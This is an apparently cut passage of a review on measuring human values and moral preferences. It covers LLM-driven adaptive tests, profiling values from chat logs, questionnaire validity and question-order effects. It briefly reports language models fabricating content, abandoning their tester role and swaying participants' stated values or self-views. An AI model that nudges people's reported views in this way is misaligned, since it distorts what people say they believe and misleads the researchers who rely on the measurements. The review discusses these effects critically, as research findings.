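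### Turning the test into a conversation

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *TestAgent*, kept the conventional adaptive test and put a language model between it and the person. The program picks an item from a bank, and the language model rephrases it as a conversational question. The person replies in their own words, and the language model converts the reply into a rating, which updates a graded response model. If the reply is off topic, contradictory or too vague to rate, the language model follows up with a similar question.

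Yu and colleagues tested it on personality, mathematics and mental health. They report that it needs 20% fewer questions for the same precision, but this figure comes from a simulation, and they calibrated the items using answers from GPT-4 playing the test-takers. With five personality questions, it predicted people's other answers correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the same selection rule without the language model. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

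Fifty volunteers who tried both TestAgent and a traditional personality test found TestAgent faster and more pleasant, but their ratings don't show whether its scores were more accurate. In a sample of 50 failed interactions, the model made things up in 34%, dropped its role as the tester in 28%, and marked correct results as wrong in another 12%.

One of TestAgent's safeguards would be risky in a value test. When a reply is unlikely given the person's current score, TestAgent treats it as a possible guess and checks it again. That makes sense in mathematics, where a weak student who gets a hard problem right may have been lucky. But a devout person who supports gay marriage hasn't made a mistake, and repeated questions could push them towards the expected answer.

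*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which 33 people had a guided conversation with a language model and took a standard 50-item personality test. The personality scores from the two methods correlated at .38 to .58, depending on the trait. Even at .58, they share only about a third of their variation. Yet participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate, so such ratings aren't good evidence that a profile agrees with a longer test.

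### Reading values from a month of chat

A program could also skip the questions and infer values from conversations people have anyway. In the study by Yun and colleagues described earlier, the chatbot posed as a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. The 20 participants talked to it for an average of 3.3 hours.

A language model predicted people's scores on the 19 values from their chats, and its predictions correlated with their own scores at about .58. The model gave the same rating as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people choosing at random on a six-point scale would come within one point 44% of the time. When the 20 participants saw charts of the predicted scores and their questionnaire scores without labels, 15 thought the questionnaire chart represented them better.

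The model's answers were slightly more consistent with one another than the participants' were, with a median internal consistency of .78 against .72. The model may have based all three answers about a value on a single impression of the person, so the higher consistency may not indicate a more reliable test, as it normally would.

Many of the model's mistakes came from topics that people hadn't discussed. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. It never came up in his chats, so the model rated it 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. When he read the explanation, he began to agree. If researchers had asked him to correct the profile, they might have recorded the model's guess as his own view.

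The questionnaire was also much quicker, with 20 minutes set aside for it. In another part of the study, language models answered questions in each participant's place, and participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. A model given only the 19 questionnaire scores did nearly as well as one given the chat logs (73% versus 77% on the researchers' scale). The chats mostly added personal details and a familiar tone.

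### Conversations that change the answer

Some researchers want the conversation to help people work out what they think. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 21 students taught a language model what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. Each student watched a few examples of a computer character picking apples among its neighbours and said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. The model suggested which features the student seemed to be using and proposed others to consider. It then showed the student the example with the most uncertain classification.

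The whole conversation served as a personal reward model, a program that judges new behaviour as that student would. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to choose whom to endanger, and the two versions scored 65% and 53%.

Conversation didn't always predict better than plain choices. For the car dilemmas, a small neural network given 30 of a person's plain choices was right 79% of the time. The conversation used only six examples but took about 18 minutes, while 30 plain choices would have taken about seven minutes at the speed people worked. The number of questions can therefore be a misleading measure of a test's length when each one needs a written explanation.

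For the apple-picking task, where people's ideas of respect differed more, the conversation gave more accurate predictions than the neural networks. But participants made the test judgments after the conversation, and several had changed their idea of respect because of the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as helping people form better-considered preferences. It also means the model was partly predicting views it had helped create, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would have captured what people thought beforehand.

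Even a model that avoids suggesting values can change people's answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to give advice on real people's dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations. The others read a fixed text with considerations written by the same three models.

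Afterward, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal goals, mostly success and power, relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the value questionnaire, similar to the typical error estimated earlier for a single value score. It had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. A conversation designed to measure values might have a different effect, but this result is a reason not to treat what people report right after a chat as their usual priorities.

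### When the group answers for the person

Any short test has to estimate the answers to questions it leaves out. A conventional test does this through shrinkage. A persona or a learned profile gives more specific estimates, and the World Values Survey results suggest that these are more accurate on average. The danger is that they are least accurate for people who don't fit the usual pattern, and that the test results don't show when this happens.

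Adaptive selection makes these errors harder to find. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a devout man opposes gay marriage. The entropy of his answer is then 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even chance, and an answer can't provide more information than that on average. The program will usually ask about something else, so he is less likely to get a chance to contradict a stereotype when the model holds it more strongly.

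The choice of personas matters too. All 2,058 in Wang and colleagues' study came from the United States, while the World Values Survey covers many countries. Giving some personas more weight helps if they already include the right kinds of people, but it can't add missing ones. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model may predict stereotyped answers for groups that its training data covers poorly. A good average score over all respondents could hide large errors for these groups.

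Researchers can check for this by asking every respondent two or three extra questions chosen at random and comparing the answers with the model's predictions, separately for each country, religion or age group. If the predictions for a group are no better than using the population average, the model's assumptions about that group aren't helping. The profile should also mark which parts come from direct answers. For the woman in the example, it should record that religion is very important to her, and that nobody asked what she thinks about women as leaders.

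## Do the questionnaires measure what they claim to measure?

The questionnaires separate broad concerns, such as compassion and respect for order, better than they separate the five, six or ten values they are meant to measure. Scores often can't be safely compared between countries, and they predicted real behaviour only weakly in the few studies that tested this. An adaptive test inherits these faults from its item bank and can make them worse, because it relies on a few items and chooses them using estimates that contain errors.

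### How many moral foundations the answers show

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire is supposed to measure five separate concerns. Researchers check such claims with factor analysis, a method for finding a small set of underlying traits that could explain why answers to some items are correlated. A loading is the strength of the link between an item and a trait, much like discrimination in item response theory. The comparative fit index, a common measure of how well the whole model fits the data, runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least .90 or .95.

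The five-trait model has mostly fitted better than models with fewer traits, but it often misses that standard. One reason is that the questionnaire mixes relevance ratings with moral statements, and someone who gives one high relevance rating tends to give others, whatever the topic. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed 464,229 people's answers with a model that accounted for the two formats, and it fitted much better. The correlations between the foundations and people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions also changed, so some earlier findings probably reflected the format as well as the content.

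In an adaptive test, this could make scores unfair. If the program picks freely from both halves, one person may get mostly relevance items and another mostly statements. A habit of calling everything relevant would then raise only the first person's score.

*A Validation Study of the Extended Relevance Scale using the D3mirt Package* looked only at the relevance half, using multidimensional item response theory. Its two samples had 1,560 and 1,380 Americans, who also answered two new items about abandoning or hurting one's group. Two traits, compassion and conformity, were clear and nearly independent. A third, collectivism, was harder to isolate because its items also reflected the other two. Republicans scored higher on conformity and Democrats on compassion, but the parties didn't differ on collectivism, although, according to the theory, conservatives care more about loyalty.

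If those results hold for the whole questionnaire, an adaptive test could measure two traits instead of five, with fewer questions. But it would lose distinctions that some researchers care about, such as whether a person objects more to cruelty or to cheating.

### When the items work differently across countries

To compare groups, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that an item relates to the trait in the same way in each group. They usually test first that the same traits appear in every group, then that each item reflects its trait equally strongly across groups (equal loadings), and finally that people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each item. If the last condition fails, a difference between two countries' averages may come from the items rather than from people's values.

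In 2012, students in 33 countries answered a 20-item version of the moral foundations questionnaire, and 27 of the samples were large enough to analyze. In each of the first nine countries, the five-trait model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this usually means the model has more traits than the answers support. When the researchers then rebuilt the model from the pooled answers, only ten of the 20 items were linked most strongly to the intended foundation.

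The rebuilt model worked in six of the next nine countries and in two of the last nine. In the six, the fit index was .87 when the loadings and average answers could differ between countries, .82 when the loadings had to be equal, and .62 when the average answers also had to be equal. These data therefore don't support ranking countries by their average scores.

The short version has only four items per foundation, and everyone saw them in the same order, which may have made the problem worse. But two other psychological questionnaires did better with the same students. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* did find the five foundations in 30 societies, though the loadings differed between Western and non-Western ones. That supports the theory more than it supports an adaptive test, which needs each item to work the same way everywhere. The criminologist Ann de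 Buck found that the Dutch version of the short form failed even the test of equal loadings, and she advises against using it.

### What the 2023 revision fixed

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire to address these problems. They tested 116 statements on 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36 of them.

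The table gives the average reliability of each foundation across the 19 countries. The last column shows how often people with the same level of the trait gave an unusual average answer, across the 114 combinations of six items and 19 countries.

| Foundation | Average reliability | Combinations that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .90 | 5.3% |
| Equality | .89 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | .83 | 11.4% |
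| Loyalty | .89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | .86 | 16.7% |
| Purity | .82 | 39.5% |

Up to 25% is acceptable by a common rule of thumb. Purity exceeds that limit, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries on it. Loyalty is only just within the limit. The loadings were almost all equal, an improvement on the old questionnaire. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality also seems justified, since the two correlated at only .21 on average.

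The reliabilities in single countries ranged from .73 to .95. *The immorality of too much money* reports lower figures for the same questionnaire, including .68 for purity in Argentina and Belgium. That paper used an older formula, which tends to give lower values when some items reflect a trait more strongly than others. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability in four studies in Spain.

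Researchers still disagree about the relevance format. Atari and colleagues dropped it because they thought it confused people and lowered reliability. Wormley and colleagues recommend keeping the relevance items and modelling the format. The study of the relevance half cites evidence that these items work better than the statements.

Researchers also still disagree about the number of foundations. The revised questionnaire had an excellent fit of .979 in a model that let every item reflect every foundation, but a fit of .896 in a standard model for comparing the 19 countries. A study of 1,099 people in Turkey also found six foundations, but five items were more closely related to a foundation other than their own, including three of the six items for authority. When the researchers grouped the foundations into two broader traits, the traits were nearly indistinguishable, so they settled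 on a single score for general moral concern.

### Abstract principles and concrete cases

Moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong by quick intuition and can't observe what drives their judgments. A questionnaire that asks people to describe their own moral thinking may therefore measure how they explain their morality rather than how they judge.

In 2022 the polling company YouGov asked 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States to judge concrete cases instead. Each of the 74 cases violated one foundation. Each person saw six pairs of cases and said which case in each pair was worse. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. People on the left and right ranked the cases almost identically, with correlations of .94 in Britain and .91 in the United States.

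A year later, 2,321 Americans compared items from the original questionnaire in the same way, and the correlation between left and right was only .37. Between strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans, the correlation was .05 for the questionnaire items and .82 for the cases. People with opposing politics seem to disagree much more about principles than about how bad particular acts are.

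Defenders of the theory can reply that the correlations exaggerate this contrast. The cases varied far more in severity than the questionnaire items did in importance, and a wider range raises the correlation between two groups even when they disagree just as much. Suppose each group's ratings differ from a set of shared ratings by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two groups then correlate at .92 if the shared ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but at only .64 if that standard deviation is 0.4.

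But this can't explain the whole result. The experiment also measured how strongly each foundation's weight depended on politics, and the link was clearly weaker with the cases for every foundation except loyalty.

The cases also left out political topics by design, which keeps party loyalty out of the answers but may exclude the issues on which moral differences matter most. An earlier study, in which 416 Americans rated similar cases one at a time, did find a strong link between politics and purity. People may also vote on their stated principles even if those principles have little to do with how they judge specific cases, such as the neglect of a dog.

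Whether a test should ask about principles or everyday cases depends on its purpose. Questions about principles suit research on political arguments. A test meant to predict how people would judge everyday behaviour should include everyday cases. It would need many of them, because in the American data the moral foundation a case violated explained only 31% of the variation in how bad people thought the cases were.

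### Neighbouring values that merge

Schwartz's questionnaires have a similar problem separating neighbouring values on the circle. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) describes analyses of the 21-item European Social Survey version in which the estimated correlations between neighbouring values were close to 1 or above it. Only hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security were clearly separate in these analyses.

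These impossible figures come from correcting for measurement error. In its simplest form, the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The Israeli students described earlier had tradition scores with a reliability of .37. If scores like these correlated at .50 with conformity scores that had a reliability of .60, the corrected correlation would be .50 / √(.37 × .60), or 1.06.

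One explanation is that people don't distinguish these values, and some researchers merged the six problem values into three pairs. Saris and colleagues argue instead that the items for a single value are too different from each other. The portraits for power, for example, describe someone who wants to be rich and someone who likes to be in charge, but wanting to be rich could equally be a sign of valuing achievement. As with the tradition scale, mixed items make the reliability estimate too low, so correcting for unreliability overestimates the correlations between values.

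They found the same problem in the full 40-item questionnaire. When they grouped the portraits more narrowly, they got 15 clearly distinct values, and a few leftover items suggested there might be more. The later 19-value questionnaire follows the same approach and measured most of its values reliably across cultures, which supports the explanation based on mixed items.

An adaptive test of several values is especially vulnerable to this error because it uses the correlations to choose questions. In the earlier example, five questions about tradition left a standard error of 0.85 for conformity. If the calibration had put the correlation between the two values at 1 instead of 0.6, the program would have reported a standard error of 0.46 for both. It would then probably have asked little about conformity, even though the answers gave almost no information about it.

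### Do the scores last?

The retests described earlier suggest that Schwartz's values are stable over time, although a single round of answers measures them imprecisely. The evidence on moral foundations is more disputed. A paper discussed on The Righteous Mind, the website for Haidt's book of that name, found that individuals' foundation scores changed substantially over time and found little sign that the foundations are heritable. The paper concluded that the theory may not explain political views, since a cause of stable political differences should itself be stable. Haidt reviewed an earlier version and notes that data from the 30-item questionnaire seem to have been added afterwards.

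Unreliable scores vary from one session to the next even when people's values haven't changed. In one of Atari and colleagues' samples, the old questionnaire had a reliability of .64 for fairness and .86 for purity. If .64 is right, people's fairness scores would correlate at only about .64 between sessions even if their views stayed the same. A short adaptive test with a reliability of .6 would have the same problem, so researchers shouldn't use two such tests to decide whether a particular person's values have changed.

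In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) gave people the same life-and-death dilemmas three times, about a week apart. Their answers were about as stable as answers to the moral foundations questionnaire, although he had expected them to change more because dilemmas are designed to be hard. New reasons that people had thought of couldn't easily explain why their answers changed, which suggests that many of the changes were noise.

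### Do the scores predict behaviour?

The Turkish study is one of the few to compare moral foundations with decisions about real money. In one game, people could contribute to a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In the other, they could give some of their money to a stranger. Scores for care correlated at .08 with contributions and .07 with gifts, so they explained less than 1% of the variation in either.

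A rival questionnaire, based on the theory that morality evolved to help people cooperate, did better, with correlations of .22 and .15. But cooperation games favor a questionnaire based on that theory, and there is no obvious reason to expect people who value chastity to be more generous to strangers.

The games were also a limited test. Only two participants, chosen by lottery, and their partners were paid based on the participants' choices. A single decision is a noisy measure of how someone usually behaves. If its reliability is .3, even a perfect test of values couldn't correlate with it above √.3, or .55. The correlation of .08 is still far below what a good test might achieve, but a fairer study would include many decisions per person.

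Studies that relate one questionnaire to another usually find stronger links, but these links are weaker evidence about behaviour. Magallares and colleagues, for example, compared moral foundations with attitudes towards migrants and people with obesity. An answering style that carries over from one questionnaire to the other can inflate such links.

Saris and colleagues cite research from 2003 that used Schwartz's values to predict everyday behaviour. They expect the narrower values to predict it better. For example, if wanting to be rich affects how much someone works and wanting to be in charge doesn't, a power score that averages the two will predict working hours less well than the item about being rich alone.

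Hypothetical dilemmas have the same weakness. In 2018 Bostyn and colleagues found that people's answers to a written trolley problem, in which sacrificing one victim saves several, often differed from what people did when faced with a real choice of that kind. The heart transplant study described earlier doesn't test whether such answers match real behavior, because it used people's choices to predict their answers to further hypothetical questions.

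### How adaptive selection magnifies the faults

An adaptive program favours items whose discrimination was estimated to be high during calibration. Some of those estimates are too high by chance, and the program is more likely to pick those items. Suppose a bank has 30 yes/no items that all have a true discrimination of 1.2, and the calibration estimates each one with a typical error of 0.2. The five highest estimates will average about 1.49.

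If these five items are well matched to the person, the program will report a standard error of 0.51, although the true figure is 0.60. A test that stops at a set precision would then stop too early. A fixed short form made from the five items with the highest estimates would also understate the error, but one made from randomly chosen items would not.

A larger calibration sample reduces the problem. With four times as many people, the typical error in each estimate falls to 0.1, and the program reports 0.55 instead of 0.51. Researchers can also choose the items using half of the calibration sample, then estimate those items' discrimination again in the other half. The new estimates won't be inflated, because they weren't used to choose the items.

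Real differences in discrimination between items can also narrow what a test measures, as in the earlier example of conservation items about religion. The table shows how strongly the loyalty and purity items in the revised moral foundations questionnaire load on their intended foundations.

| Loyalty item | Loading | Purity item | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by people disloyal to their country | .83 | Chastity is a virtue | .84 |
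| Children should learn loyalty to their country | .78 | Admires virginity until marriage | .79 |
| Everyone should defend their country | .70 | Uneasy about a harmless sexual fetish | .48 |
| Everyone should love their community | .37 | Upset by foul language | .29 |
| Pride when a community member wins abroad | .27 | Prefers natural medicines | .25 |
| A team's strength comes from loyalty | .10 | The body is like a temple | .21 |

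An item's information is roughly proportional to λ² / (1 − λ²), where λ is its loading. By that measure, the three items about one's country provide about 95% of the information on loyalty, and the three about sex provide about 95% of the information on purity. An adaptive test that asked three questions about each foundation would usually choose these items, and so would measure patriotism and sexual conservatism. Everyone who takes the fixed questionnaire at least answers the other six items too, though these add little to the measurement of the shared trait.

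Content balancing would prevent this, but it would lose a lot of information. If the purity test had to include items on chastity, foul language and natural medicines, it would provide only 56% of the information from all six items. Better items about diet, cleanliness or sacred places might help. If answers to those were still only weakly correlated with answers about chastity, it would be more honest to report separate scores than to average them and call the result purity.

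Items that work differently in one group distort scores most in short tests. Suppose two groups have the same values, but one item is easier for the second group to agree with by one unit on the θ scale. For example, people who don't value tradition might still agree with a statement about going to religious festivals if they live somewhere where everyone goes. The table shows how much higher the second group would score on average if its members are at θ = 0, every other item has a discrimination of 1.5, and all the items are located at 0 for the first group.

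| Length of test | Faulty item has a discrimination of 1.5 | Faulty item has a discrimination of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 30 items | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In a five-item test, the faulty item shifts the average about five times as far as in a 30-item test. If the item has a high discrimination, the shift doubles, and the program is also more likely to choose the item. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference above 0.09, so in either case the five-item result would look like a real difference in values. Testing more people wouldn't help, because everyone in the second group answers the same faulty item.

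Adaptive selection can occasionally protect against a bad item. The statement that the body is like a temple differed more between countries than any other purity item, but it had the lowest loading, so a program would rarely choose it. Designers can't count on this, so they need to check every item for invariance across the groups they plan to compare. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely run such tests and that violations are common when they do.

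If an item fails the check, the simplest remedy is to remove it. The designer can also give it a different location for each group, as long as enough other items work the same way in all the groups to keep the scores on one scale. The program would then have to know which group a person belongs to, and two people who gave identical answers could get different scores. That is reasonable for comparing countries but harder to justify for religion or ethnicity, where people often belong to more than one group or would rather not say.

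## Does the order of questions change the answers?

An item can also work differently for two people because they answered different questions before it. These order effects can be large for moral dilemmas. In one experiment, most people approved of an act when they judged it first, and most rejected it when they judged it last. The effects look smaller for personality items and abstract principles, which are closer to what a value questionnaire asks about. But order effects are a bigger problem for adaptive tests than for fixed ones, because the order of questions in an adaptive test depends on the person's answers.

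### Why order matters more in an adaptive test

A fixed test usually asks everyone the questions in the same order, so any order effect is similar for everyone and largely cancels out when researchers compare people. Some fixed tests shuffle the questions instead, which turns the effect into random error. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so the order effect may differ between people in ways that aren't random.

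Suppose Nina and Paul both have an average attachment to tradition (θ = 0) and take the five-question tradition test described earlier. The opening statement is located at 0, so each has a 50% chance of agreeing. Nina happens to agree and Paul to disagree, which puts their estimates at 0.61 and −0.61. The program then shows Nina a stronger statement, located at 0.5, and Paul a milder one, at −0.5.

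If order has no effect, the test soon corrects the accident. Nina has a 27% chance of agreeing with the stronger statement, and Paul has a 73% chance of agreeing with the milder one. On average, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 1.21 to 0.76 after the second answer. But if they want to sound consistent, and each answers as if their position were half a unit closer to the answer they just gave, both have a 50% chance of agreeing and the average gap shrinks only to 1.16.

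A wish to be consistent would distort a fixed test too. But in the adaptive test, Nina and Paul have also seen different statements by the third question. Suppose Nina rejected the stronger statement and Paul accepted the milder one, which is the most likely outcome. If the stronger statement reminded Nina of her grandparents and made her feel half a unit more traditional, her chance of agreeing with the next statement rises from 38% to 62%. If the milder one made customs seem trivial to Paul, his chance could fall from 62% to 38%. In a fixed test, both would have read the same statement, which would probably have influenced them in a similar way.

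A researcher can't detect this problem from the finished tests. People who saw the stronger statement may agree more with later ones because of the reminder, or because they were already more traditional, which is why the program showed it to them. *Branched adaptive testing with a Rasch model calibrated test* (Kubinger, Reif and Yanagida, 2011) raises a similar concern about intelligence tests. If an item's position affects the answers, it isn't fair to compare people who saw it at different positions.

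### Small effects in questionnaires

The closest thing to a direct test is Hol and Mellenbergh's experiment on school attitudes, described earlier. The format of the test, including an adaptive order, had at most medium effects on the scores.

Some personality researchers have found that items correlate more strongly with the total score when they come later in a questionnaire, perhaps because answering makes people more aware of the trait. A later analysis suggested a more specific cause that depended on an item's content as well as its position. If so, designers can't assume one correction will suit every item. In *Does Item Order or Context Matter?*, the psychometrician David Andrich says researchers have to check for order effects in every new combination of items and people.

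In forced-choice tests, people compare statements shown together. The Thurstonian model allows for a statement losing to a more attractive one, but it assumes that each statement's own appeal and loading stay the same whatever appears beside it. Lin and Brown (2017) tested this assumption in *Influence of Context on Item Parameters in Forced-Choice Personality Assessments*, using one questionnaire with blocks of three statements and another with the same blocks and a fourth statement added to each.

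Lin (2020) concludes in *Asking the Right Questions* that the assumption mostly held in large samples and that people's scores stayed very stable despite minor violations. This is encouraging for adaptive forced-choice tests, which keep putting statements into new combinations. But the finding is about the effect of other statements in the same block, and a question answered several minutes earlier might have a different effect.

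### Large effects in moral dilemmas

Most experiments on question order and moral judgment use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man.

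Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, presented three sets of dilemmas in opposite orders. Order affected the answers in the set whose dilemmas were all of one kind, but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed the data one dilemma at a time and found some effects in those two sets too. For example, agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5 when people judged it first, but only 1.5 when they judged it after two dilemmas about killing a healthy person to save five patients. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a planned test, because the researchers already had the results and could look for a pattern in them.

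Wiegmann and colleagues then ran a planned test with 50 people. Half judged five trolley dilemmas in order from Push to Switch, and the other half judged them in reverse. The three dilemmas in between kept the change from one dilemma to the next small. When Switch came first, 32% disagreed with diverting the trolley, compared with 68% when it came last. The average rating of Push was the same in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 also disagreed with diverting the trolley in Switch.

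Wiegmann and colleagues think the effect was so large because each dilemma closely resembled the one before, though they didn't test a sequence in which the dilemmas differed more. If they are right, adaptive tests could be especially prone to order effects, because as the estimate stabilizes, the program picks statements of increasingly similar strength, often on the same topic.

Expertise doesn't seem to reduce order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found similar effects in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. When Switch came first, 24% rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when Push came first. The effects were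 no smaller for philosophers, even those who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. Telling people to reflect and giving them an extra 15 seconds before they could answer didn't reduce the effects either.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies with 1,023 people in total. In one study, participants decided whether a hospital should let a patient end his life there so that he could donate his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. Another study concerned shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a crew member. In one case, two senior sailors killed the apprentice in his sleep, and in the other, the crew drew lots and the captain lost.

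For each case, the table compares ratings from people who judged it first with ratings from people who had already judged other cases. The effect size d is the difference between the two mean ratings, measured in standard deviations. In the Drop version of the trolley problem, someone pulls a lever to drop the victim into the trolley's path.

| Experiment and scale | Case | Judged first | Judged later | d |
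|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and colleagues (1–6, higher is better) | Switch | 4.08 | 2.68 | 0.95 |
| | Push | 2.16 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman (1–7, higher is worse) | Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| | Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| | Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Organ donors (0–100, higher is better) | Multiple sclerosis | 57.9 | 43.4 | 0.43 |
| | Depression | 32.8 | 27.2 | 0.18 |
| Shipwreck (0–100, higher is better) | Apprentice killed | 51.5 | 36.2 | 0.51 |
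| | Captain killed after drawing lots | 69.3 | 64.4 | 0.18 |

In each experiment, order affected some cases much more than others. Most of the clear shifts were towards the judgment of the earlier case, but people found killing the apprentice less reasonable after judging the fairer case with the captain. A third study, with 300 people, found the same contrast, with guilty verdicts in the apprentice case rising from 71% to 92% when people had judged the captain case first. Because the effect can go in either direction, researchers can't remove it by subtracting a standard amount from later answers.

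### Where order matters less

Questions about principles may be less sensitive to order than dilemmas. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, order affected how many philosophers accepted this doctrine, with 62% accepting it in one order and 46% in the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most value items are closer to principles like this than to trolley problems.

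The content of earlier questions still influenced the answers. Among philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said that helping several people by harming one face to face is morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. An adaptive test changes which questions people see as well as their order, so it could cause both kinds of shift.

Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, asked people to judge how wrong an act was and how much punishment it deserved. Order affected judgments of punishment but not of wrongness, probably because the punishment question was more ambiguous. Value items with a clear meaning may therefore be less sensitive to order than vague ones.

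Published studies probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments on whether describing the same outcome positively or negatively changes moral judgments. They found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations and signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. Nobody seems to have combined the experiments on order this way. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of research in several disciplines, describes the evidence on order and similar influences as limited by methodological problems.

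### Which answers to trust

Whether later answers are better evidence than earlier ones depends on why order matters.

| Cause | Example in a value test | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | A question about festivals brings back happy memories just before one about customs | Usually the earlier answers |
| Wish to be consistent | Someone who has praised tradition feels obliged to keep praising it | The earlier answers, because later ones partly repeat them |
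| Learning about the subject | Comparing several patients helps someone decide how much waiting time should matter | The later answers |
| Fatigue | Someone starts choosing the same option every time | The earlier answers |

Priming and learning can look alike when an earlier question changes a later answer. A reminder that fades within minutes makes the later answer a worse guide to someone's lasting values, but a reminder of something they would always want to consider makes it a better one.

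Experiments haven't settled which cause is most important. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* argues that a wish to be consistent can't explain why people judged the apprentice case more harshly after the captain case. The researchers suspected that the captain case made people realize that drawing lots would have been fairer. But when a prosecutor simply pointed this out, the rating fell by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. After the captain case, it fell by 0.74 points. Students who discussed the apprentice case in groups were no more likely to convict than students who judged it alone.

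Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people look for a reason when they forbid something but not when they allow it. Someone who rejects pushing the man might adopt the rule "never kill an innocent person" and apply it to every later dilemma. If they still accept the rule a week later, the test has helped them work out what they think. If they don't, they were probably just trying to be consistent.

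Asking people whether the order affected them may not help, because 61% of those who judged both shipwreck cases said the first hadn't affected their second answer. It would be better to ask the same questions again a week later in a different order. If answers from late in the first session predict the new answers better than those from early in it, people were probably learning. Such learning seems less likely for general values than for unfamiliar choices, because most adults have had years to decide how much they care about family customs, but few have had to choose between two kidney patients.

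### The same kidney patients ten times

People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to question order. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the second, larger study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and weight. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognize. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

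For the three easy pairs in each study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the average rate of inconsistent answers to the harder pairs at 10–18%, but their figures for individual pairs are somewhat lower, with people departing from their usual answer 12–14% of the time in the larger study and 5–10% in the smaller one. People contradict themselves more often than these rates suggest, because someone who departs from their usual answer 13% of the time will give two different answers about 23% of the time when they see the same pair twice.

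Carelessness probably wasn't the main reason for inconsistent answers, because people took longer over them. On one pair of patients, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. They were also less consistent when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal.

An adaptive test chooses such close calls on purpose, so it will collect more unstable answers than a random set of questions would. The usual item response models account for this by treating an answer to a close call as partly chance. A method that permanently rules out weights after every choice makes no such allowance, so one unstable answer can rule out the correct weights.

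Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs when fitted with the simpler of two methods. For a simulated person who always applied one rule to the same questions, agreement was 89%, because 60 answers aren't enough to identify the rule exactly. Roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between sessions could therefore come from limited data, and the rest from people changing how they weighed the features.

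### When adaptive questions lose to random ones

Changing weights are a particular problem for an adaptive program, because it uses early answers to choose later questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. In most of the simulations, each person scored a case by multiplying each feature by a weight drawn at random between −1 and 1, then adding the results. They varied the number of features from three to 15. After up to 50 comparisons, they measured how often the program's estimated weights predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons.

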